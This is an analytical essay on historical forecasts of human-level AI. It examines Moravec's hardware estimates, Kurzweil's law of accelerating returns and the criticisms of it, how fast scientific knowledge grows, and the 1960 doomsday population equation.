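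Moravec's later accounts agree with this. In his 1998 preface, he says the book had predicted humanlike performance in personal computers in forty years, though he gives their price as $10,000. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) adds that by the mid-1980s he no longer thought anyone was likely to build a supercomputer for AI. Reading 2010 as his date for AI therefore attributes to him a plan he had already abandoned. He had something similar in mind in the 1970s, when he hoped for a crash programme.

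| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for billions of dollars | About ten years after a crash programme began |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A personal computer | About 2028 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | The 2020s |
| 2009 | 10^14 | A home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

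Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between his first forecast and his fourth, partly because he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes. The assumed cost of the machine fell about a millionfold, from billions of dollars to $1,000, which pushed the date back more. In the 2009 revision, which Grace quotes, he said that reductions in cost and size had slowed since 1990, but she found no evidence that prices were falling more slowly.

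Moravec was less consistent about when the intelligence would follow. In a reply to one reader in 1998, he said he was working patiently towards AI around 2020. In the preface he wrote that May, he put humanlike competence in $1,000 computers forty years away, in about 2038. He described four generations of robots, a decade apart, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. On that schedule, fast enough hardware would arrive about a decade before anyone knew how to use it fully.

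### Which researchers' computers count?

Moravec's hardware forecast gives a date for AI only if AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do. As evidence that it does, Moravec says that from 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because researchers moved from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990, the price of their machines stopped falling and the power available to AI programs began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same years, programs began to recognise speech and robots began to drive across country.

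The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the pace of AI progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any researcher could use. If it depended on the median, he pointed out, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. He also suspected that chess, vision and speech were a biased sample, since many AI researchers had avoided them because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster machines might not help.

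Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a $100,000 computer that performs 100 MIPS, and the computing power available at that price doubles every year. Each researcher then has 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the same budget is shared among fewer researchers, each gets a more powerful computer and reaches that level sooner: in year 19 with 500 researchers, year 17 with 125, and year 14 with ten. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error to succeed. Hanson replied that the model lacked an equation for how machines and researchers together produce discoveries. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

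Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he maintained that computing power set the pace of progress "under current circumstances". He partly accepted Hanson's objection by saying that human intuition depends on terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Limits on computing and knowledge later became hard to separate, because developers now use large amounts of computing to put knowledge into a model by training it on data.

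The largest machines proved a better basis for forecasting than the ones ordinary researchers could afford, which would have missed most of the growth in training compute. Moravec had dismissed an AI project costing hundreds of millions of dollars because too few people thought it would pay off, but a single company now spends billions on computing in one quarter.

### The speed arrived on time

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. He reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion operations per second. The system reached the speed he had forecast in 1988 for a $10 million supercomputer, several years early.

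Moravec's 1998 target took longer to reach. At Grace's 2015 price of $3 per billion FLOP/s, 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s would have cost about $90,000. In 2020, Nvidia launched the RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card with about that peak speed. Counting one FLOP for each instruction is stricter and raises the target to 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 5090 reached that speed in January 2025 for $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1997 money. These prices exclude the rest of the computer, and programs rarely reach peak speed, but either conversion supports Moravec's forecast of the 2020s.

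Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, store about a byte each, or 100 terabytes in all. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of that. Memory often limits AI models in use, so a card with the brain's estimated speed is still not the complete machine he described.

Fast hardware also did not produce intelligence by itself. Grace calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, but no program could turn that speed into a worker's abilities. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) had hoped that "universal robots" capable of almost any simple chore would exist by 2010, but they did not appear. Grace had noted that passing this price threshold uneventfully would rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important, and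 would begin to count against milder views, such as that it is fairly important.

Yudkowsky objects to the whole method because the date of AGI depends on the computing available, what researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for available computing. Yudkowsky also points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts. The comparison is useful but a little unfair, because operations per second limit what a program can do much more directly than electricity does. Even so, the brain's speed shows how much computing evolution's design needs, and engineers may need more or less.

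### Running a brain-sized system and training one

Moravec's 100 million MIPS is the speed at which a finished program must run to match a brain, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a program. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimates the brain's speed at about 10^15 FLOP/s. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so at that speed their brain has performed about 10^24 FLOP while growing up and learning.

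A $1,000 computer that just matched the brain's speed would therefore need 30 years to do as much computing as a person's brain does by age 30. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need a machine about 116 times as fast. This assumes that the training method learns as efficiently as a child, which no one has shown. In her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much more computing a real method would need.

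Moravec distinguished between training a robot and running it. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's computing power, then copy the results into every robot. Such a machine could perform 30 years of a brain's computing in 12 days. But his dates depended on the price of the robot's computer, not the factory's. The training cost matters less when spread over millions of copies, but someone has to pay it before the first copy exists. According to Erdil, the largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP only around 2023, well after large computers had passed the brain's estimated speed.

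### Reasoning from the brain when there is no trend

Erdil defends brain-based forecasts for tasks that AI can't yet do. He accepts that extending the trend is often more reliable where AI already has some competence. But there is no trend to extend where every system scores close to zero, and forecasters then tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of the current kind. Hanson did something similar in 2012, when he asked experts how far AI had come in 20 years and extrapolated to human-level AI in a century or more. Erdil also cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that listed what AI could and couldn't do. It had no entry for programming, mathematics or question answering, which were all prominent AI abilities by 2025.

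The brain is proof that a physical system can do these tasks with limited resources. Erdil lists four resources that should be enough for a neural network to match it: 10^15 FLOP/s to run, 10^24 FLOP to train, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He argues that developers already have the first three for most tasks. He concedes that AI still falls short of people in many areas, which is evidence that developers lack the algorithm.

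To estimate when researchers might find the algorithm, Erdil also considers how much computation the search will take. His upper limit is 10^45 FLOP, the most useful computation that evolution could have done, and he estimates that people have already used up to 10^30. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between the two. Total computing should grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 remaining factors of ten and gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to account for uncertainty about the model. He then argues that the chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute to train and run it.

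The 20% follows from the limits he chose. If 10^40 FLOP were always enough, the same calculation would give 30%. More importantly, a good algorithm may depend on an idea that more computing doesn't help people find, and no one can estimate from the brain's speed how long finding it will take.

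## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, who built early reading machines and speech-recognition software, made a hardware forecast much like Moravec's, but he also claimed to know why the growth would continue. He saw technology as a continuation of biological evolution and thought both speed up because each stage produces better tools for making the next. If he is right, the ideas needed for AI should arrive as predictably as the hardware.

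Kurzweil presented the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the argument step by step. A single technology follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, and levels off near its limits. Engineers then find another way to do the same job, which starts a new S-curve, and the successive curves together form an exponential. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the next round of improvement, so the doubling time gets shorter.

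Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of speed per $1,000 for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law covered only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over.

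Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of progress as a whole doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure treats each decade as if it ran entirely at the rate reached at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the same assumption gives about 14,800 years. More importantly, progress has no unit, so nobody can check whether its rate doubles.

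### The equations

Kurzweil's essay includes a small model. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Better knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers add to knowledge more quickly. The result is ordinary exponential growth. To make the growth accelerate, Kurzweil added spending on computing, N, which he assumed grows exponentially at some rate g:

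dW/dt = c₂NV, with N = N₀ · e^(gt)

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂N₀ · e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip, since it simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only in a straight line. But his assumptions do lead to the "double exponential" he wanted, and the formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data is one:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

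The model depends on spending that rises exponentially without limit. It also assumes that each addition to knowledge improves computers by the same amount, however much people already know. Kurzweil called this assumption conservative, because separate improvements multiply each other's effects, and he repeated the point in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). But discoveries may become harder to make as the easy ones run out, and the model has no term for that.

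### From $1,000 computers to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that speed around 2023 and the speed of ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race, around 2049.

Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come from scanning brains in ever finer detail and copying their methods. In the 2005 book he predicted effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges converse by text with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

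The date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation in the same book, which rounds the brain's speed to 10^16 calculations per second. Kurzweil wrote that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. Spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add 10^35 annually. Ten billion human brains perform 10^26, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of humanity, which Kurzweil took as the singularity.

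Kurzweil chose the figure of a billion himself, and at his own growth rates a figure of a million would have brought the date forward by about seven years. He also says that nothing becomes infinite in 2045, and that growth will only seem infinitely fast to people with unenhanced brains. The writer Kevin Kelly, who put Kurzweil's date at about 2040 in The Technium, objected that a singularity of this kind is always near, because an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. Kurzweil replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which outsiders can hardly see, not to a point of infinity. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a curve of computer speed can't show when people will stop being able to follow events.

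Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He lowered his estimate of the brain's speed to 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's figure, and gave more weight to neural networks trained on large amounts of data. At his growth rates, this hundredfold cut would bring the 2029 date forward by about six years, so keeping it suggests that hardware no longer determined the date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his earlier claim that people would multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045, but in a 2024 interview with the Guardian he said a millionfold.

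### Checking the hardware curve

Because Kurzweil published his formula, anyone can compare it with later prices.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000, by the formula | Doubling time, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Nvidia's $1,999 RTX 5090, the 2025 graphics card that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, performs about 5 × 10^13 standard operations per second per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula is a thousand times too high by this measure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because he was counting the simple arithmetic of neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional computing. Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second for the same card at its lowest precision,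 which would make the formula about 30 times too high. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) found a shortfall of about a thousandfold in his earlier forecast that a computer costing a few thousand dollars would match the brain in 2019, but its example is an expensive Apple desktop, which is a poor guide to the price of cheap computing.

The predicted acceleration has failed more clearly than the predicted level. From the formula's value for 2000 to the RTX 5090, speed per dollar doubled every 21 months on average, or every 15 to 16 months at the lowest precision. Even the lowest-precision rate is slightly slower than the formula's rate for 2000, and under the formula the doubling time should have fallen to 11 months by 2025. The price-performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled only every 30 months from 2019 to 2025, which is the formula's rate for about 1940.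 Speed per dollar would have to double every six or seven months for 20 years to reach 10^26 in 2045.

Kurzweil correctly predicted that a new approach would follow when single processors stopped getting much faster, but he expected nanotube computers, which never reached the market. Chip makers instead turned to graphics processors, which are still made of silicon but have thousands of small units working in parallel. He was also right that spending on computing would grow sharply. In his model, the extra spending makes each dollar buy ever more speed, but in practice it has mostly bought more chips.

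### Selected milestones

Kurzweil meant the law to cover far more than computing. A chart in his 2005 book plots major events from the early universe to the personal computer, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events get shorter toward the present.

Critics objected that the pattern depends on who chooses the events. Suppose a historian remembers one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from ten. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. They shrink tenfold each time, but only because the historian remembers fewer events from the more distant past. A list made the same way in 1900 would have shown the gaps shrinking toward 1900.

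Much of the chart's data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes assembling 302 milestones from 15 lists and grouping them into 28 clusters. Only 12 of the lists were independent. One had no dates until Modis added them, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis concedes that fading memory alone could explain the acceleration. In his final list, each cluster is on average about 2.2 times closer to the present than the one before, which fits that explanation well.

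### Modis's logistic reading

Modis also argued that the same data, taken at face value, may point to a slowdown. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, the change due to milestone i is

ΔCᵢ = I / Δtᵢ

where I is the shared importance and Δtᵢ the gap until the next one. Modis plotted these changes by milestone number and fitted two curves. An exponential keeps rising, and because each step takes less time than the last, it becomes hyperbolic in calendar time. The alternative was the bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve, which peaks and then falls. As *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes, the data can be read either as the first half of a logistic curve or as the approach to a singularity.

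The two curves fitted the past about equally well but gave sharply different forecasts. After the internet, which Modis dated to 1995, the exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after. The logistic put the next one in 2033 and another in 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the milestones due by 2018 on the exponential never appeared.

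Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, 28 years after the internet. His earlier logistic curve predicted a gap of 38 years, and the exponential version predicted 14. This is strong evidence against the exponential, though Kurzweil never based his 2045 date for the singularity on that curve. It is weaker evidence for the logistic, which was closer but predicted the milestone a decade too late. Modis's new fit places the peak of change around the present and the next cluster of milestones in about 2050. However, the fitted peak falls at milestone 13.7, and he fitted the curve to milestones 1 to 13, so no data point lies on the falling side.

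Modis gave a more general answer to Kurzweil's claim that a new technology always takes over: a chain of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve. The discovery of the chemical elements did so, in four waves over three centuries. In Modis's calculations, the small curves are shortest near both ends of the large one. When products last 30% as long as the longest-lived one, the process is either 13% or 87% complete. The shorter cycles that Kurzweil interpreted as acceleration could therefore also mean that a technology is nearly exhausted.

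It is very hard to tell which from early data. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population from the time of Christ to 2000 and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, while his fit to recent decades levels off at around nine billion. His predictions of saturation also did badly. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall for some time at 33% of the population, but by 2024 about two-thirds of the whole world was online. In 2012 he thought that transistor counts would rise less than eightfold before Moore's law ended. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about 30 times as many.

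### Would the curve survive a different history?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a test for models that fit a curve to history without specifying causes. The test is to imagine a change to some past event that should not matter under the model, and ask whether the curve would plausibly have stayed the same. If not, the fit is probably a coincidence.

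Kurzweil's curve spans mass extinctions and meteor impacts but doesn't account for them, which implies that they don't affect the pace. Armstrong therefore imagined adding a few more. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had missed, or another had struck ten million years later, it is hard to see why intelligent life would still have appeared at the same time. A delay of 1% of the 66 million years since that impact would be longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

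Moore's law did better when Armstrong imagined extra economic disasters, since he judged that real ones had hardly affected it. A reader objected that he had tested Moore's law less harshly by leaving out asteroid impacts. Armstrong replied that he had tested each model only against the kind of shock that occurred in the period it covered. He granted that a worldwide communist takeover might have broken the trend, because communist countries' computer industries seem not to have kept up with it.

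The test depends on judgment, since nobody can rerun history. A defender of Kurzweil could also say that a disaster only shifts the curve and that acceleration then resumes. But if the curve can shift by a million years, it gives no reason to expect a singularity in 2045, and the dates have to come from the computing data alone.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They accepted that hardware might keep improving but disputed Kurzweil's forecast for software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides their argument according to three possible routes to a human-level program.

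- Scientists could come to understand the brain well enough to copy its methods. But neuroscience has advanced through irregular discoveries, such as the ability of adult brains to rewire themselves, with no sign of an exponential trend.
- Engineers could duplicate a brain from a scan. They would still need to know how its parts behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not show how to simulate its flight.
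- Researchers could build something equivalent from scratch. In 2011, Allen and Greaves saw no steady acceleration in AI research that would get them there by 2045.

They expected a "complexity brake" on every route. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more complicated they find it, so each further step takes more work. This is the reverse of Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which knowledge makes the next discovery easier.

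AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves never measured the speed of progress or the distance left to go. Slow progress could still reach the goal by 2045 if the goal were close enough. Allen and Greaves showed that Kurzweil had not established his date for software, but they did not show that the date is wrong.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written to answer such criticisms. Allen had said that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil replied by comparing it to thermodynamics, where the unpredictable movements of many molecules produce predictable results for the gas as a whole. On software, he cited a report to the White House about a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988.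 Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

Kurzweil's main argument against the complexity brake was based on the size of the genome. He estimated that its roughly 800 million bytes would compress to 50 million, and that about half of those describe the brain. That is too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections separately, so most of the structure must come from repeating simple patterns and from learning. The argument sets a rough limit on how much information the design needs, but not on how long people will take to find a design, because a short program can be very hard to discover.

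Events since 2011 have supported Kurzweil's conclusion more than his reasoning. The largest complete wiring diagram of an adult brain, published in 2024, maps the roughly 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly, so brain scanning is far behind his schedule. Progress came instead from building systems from scratch, an approach for which Allen and Greaves saw no evidence. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had replied that engineers can model systems they don't understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but his point applies better to language models, which developers train on text and then struggle to explain.

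### Does knowledge double?

Kurzweil never measured the knowledge W in his model, apart from its effect on computers. Others have tried to measure knowledge by counting documents. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price found in the early 1960s that the number of scientific journals had grown tenfold every 50 years since about 1750. Price did not expect this to last, because if it did, there would eventually be more scientists than people. He treated the exponential as the early part of a logistic curve.

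In 2015, Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz published a more detailed estimate, based on the older works cited in papers from 1980 to 2012. The number of these works grew by less than 1% a year until the mid-eighteenth century, by 2–3% until the period between the world wars, and by 8–9% after that. This looks like Kurzweil's rising growth rate, but the method, like his milestones, undercounts older work. Scientists mostly cite recent papers, and a forgotten paper from 1850 isn't counted at all. In 2021, Bornmann, Mutz and Robin Haunschild used publication databases instead and found average growth of 4.1% a year.

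Patent counts grow at a similar pace. The United States granted about 62,000 utility patents (the ordinary kind for inventions) in 1980 and 354,000 in 2019. The number then fell for several years. Changes in law can raise or lower these counts even when inventiveness stays the same. For example, American courts made software easier to patent in the 1990s.

| What is counted | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
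|---|---|---|
| Scientific journals (Price) | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Cited works since the world wars (Bornmann and Mutz) | 8–9% | 8–9 years |
| Publications (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz) | 4.1% | 17 years |
| US utility patents, 1980–2019 | 4.6% | 15 years |
| Medical knowledge in 2020 (Densen's projection) | 32-fold | 73 days |

The last row, one of the most repeated claims about the growth of knowledge, comes from a 2011 article on medical education by Peter Densen, a physician at the University of Iowa. He wrote that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in 1950, seven years in 1980 and 3.5 years in 2010, and that it would take 73 days in 2020. Densen presented these figures as estimates, but did not define a unit of medical knowledge or describe a repeatable calculation.

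Densen's projection of a 73-day doubling time in 2020 does not follow from his other figures. The doubling time halved in the 30 years to 2010, and at that pace it would have been about 2.8 years in 2020. To reach 73 days, it had to fall more than 17-fold in a decade. Densen also wrote that students graduating in 2020 would see four doublings of knowledge during their training, but at 73 days each, four doublings take less than ten months. PubMed, the main database of medical papers, held about 30 million records in 2020 and has grown by roughly 5% a year, which doubles it in about 14 years. The claim therefore rests on one unexplained projection, and writers who cite it as a finding give it more authority than it had in Densen's article.

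Even an accurate count of papers would not measure knowledge. A paper can repeat an earlier result, be one of three reports of the same experiment, or be wrong. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure how much new work changes its field, using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A work's score moves towards +1 when later papers cite it without citing its sources, which suggests it has replaced them, and towards −1 when they cite both. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. The number of high-scoring papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers multiplied.

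Some of that decline may come from incomplete records. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a paper with no recorded references automatically scores +1, because nobody can cite its sources. Such entries are more common among old papers, often because the database is missing their references. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline persists after they account for them. Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a separate problem, which is that reference lists have grown longer. A later paper is therefore more likely to cite both a work and one of its sources, which lowers scores even if science hasn't changed.

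The size of the decline is therefore in doubt, and so is any claim that science is in decline. But Kurzweil's law faces a problem even if there was no decline. If the rate of progress doubled every decade from 2001, it would be almost six times as high by 2026. At 4.1% a year, the yearly output of papers would have grown only 2.7-fold over that period, so the average paper would also need to have become about twice as valuable, and few people think it has.

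### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* are unusually easy to grade because the book contains long lists of them for 2009 and 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the 2009 list into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false, and a separate group of volunteers graded them through Youtopia, a website that awarded points for good deeds. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* describes how 34 volunteers each graded up to 105 statements from the 2019 list, in random order and on the same scale. Armstrong asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

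| Graders | Year predicted | True or weakly true | Undecidable | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil gave himself much higher grades. In one count he had 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 right, and in another 127 of 147, or 86%. Some of the gap comes from definitions. A reader of Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil appeared to count a processor with several cores as several computers, which helped a prediction about how many computers people would carry. He also seemed to call a product common once shops sold it, even if few people had bought one.

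The volunteers' grades have weaknesses too. Most of the volunteers were readers of one website, LessWrong, and they could not always know how widespread a technology was. Many of the statements are not independent, so one mistake about virtual reality produced several false predictions. Other statements were easy to get right. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would stay conventional, and at least one volunteer marked the first part false and the second part true. Nobody has graded a comparable list by another forecaster from 1999, so it is unclear whether 24% is good or bad for predictions 20 years ahead. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

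Kurzweil tended to be too optimistic about devices that people wear or carry inside their bodies. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he expected computers to "disappear" by 2009, with glasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto the retina. He did better on software. Another reader observed in 2020 that his predictions of speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks had all come true, though mostly in the previous few years. He also predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely in 2019, which was false that year but came true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been ready for years, but people preferred to meet in person.

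Kurzweil's date for AI can also be compared with other people's. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether that was in the 1960s or the 2000s. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just before they die. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used Kurzweil's 1999 book as one of five detailed case studies.

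The study's best-known result, the match between expert and non-expert predictions that Sarma and colleagues cite, rested on an error. Grace reported in 2016 that the published data did not record who was an expert. The two researchers had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on an expert's authority, and both agreed they had made a mistake. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years away does not depend on that column. Kurzweil's prediction falls outside the cluster because he chose 2029 when it was 30 years away and has never changed the date.

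### How to judge 2029

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges will interview a computer and three people by text, for two hours each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three people. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Their conversations lasted five minutes, so the judges had much less time to detect a machine than the bet allows.

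Winning the bet would not establish Kurzweil's stronger claim, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI will by 2029 "do everything that any human being can do". That claim requires an AI system to match skilled people across the full range of human work, including long projects and tasks it had not trained for. It would be false if there were still a few important jobs that only people could do at the end of 2029, even if machines were far ahead in mathematics and programming. Read literally, "everything" also includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, so the claim would require robots that could do those jobs.

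The arrival of human-level AI in 2029 would confirm Kurzweil's date but would not prove his law of accelerating returns. He derived the date from cheap computers and software copied from the brain, whereas developers have spent billions of dollars training networks on text. The law predicts that the doubling time of computing speed per dollar will keep shrinking, and researchers can test that against prices in 2029 whether or not human-level AI has arrived.

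## The 1960 doomsday equation and hyperbolic growth

Kurzweil's curve for computing rises very steeply but never becomes infinite, unlike the curve in an older forecast of world population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation to two thousand years of population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The equation still matters to AI forecasts because economists later found a plausible cause for the growth it describes, and some forecasters think AI could restart the same process.

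### How the equation reaches infinity

Biologists usually expect a population to grow more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. That assumption leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at feeding and protecting itself. They therefore made the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

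dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a and k are constants. When k is 1, the percentage growth rate is proportional to N, which makes the growth hyperbolic. Solving the equation takes four steps.

1. Collect the terms in N on one side: N^(−1 − 1/k) dN = a dt.
2. Integrate both sides: −k · N^(−1/k) = a · t + constant.
3. Write the constant as −a · t₀ and rearrange: N^(−1/k) = (a/k)(t₀ − t).
4. Raise both sides to the power −k: N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a)^k.

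At t₀ the denominator is zero and N is infinite. N can grow without limit by a finite date because each doubling takes less time than the last. With k close to 1, a doubling takes about half the time left until t₀. If 64 years remain, the next doubling takes about 32 years, the one after that 16, and then 8, 4 and 2. No matter how many doublings follow, they all fit within the 64 years.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. The best fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.990. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

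They also claimed that the method would have let Charlemagne predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the evidence of their own time. But they measured these errors against their own fitted date rather than an actual event, so the exercise shows only that the fit was fairly stable. Extended backwards, the curve gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

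According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster wanted to draw attention to accelerating growth and did not really expect an infinite population. He proposed a "peoplo-stat", a set of controls such as heavy taxes on large families, to keep the average family at slightly more than two children.

### When the curve and the world parted

In 1960, 66.87 years remained until t₀. Raising that number to the power 0.990 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. The table repeats the calculation for later years. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) lists the recorded figures up to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the later ones are United Nations estimates. Each growth rate is the yearly average since the year in the row above.

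| Year | Curve (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Growth, curve | Growth, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | | |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.15 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.84 | 7.0% | 1.2% |

World population was above the equation's curve until the mid-1990s. In the 1960s it was also growing faster than the curve, and a forecaster who relied on the growth rate alone would have moved doomsday earlier, to about 2020. But growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*) and fell below the curve's rate during the 1970s. Population took about 20 more years to fall below the curve itself. *End of the world in 2026?* plots later data against the curve and puts the visible break at around 2000.

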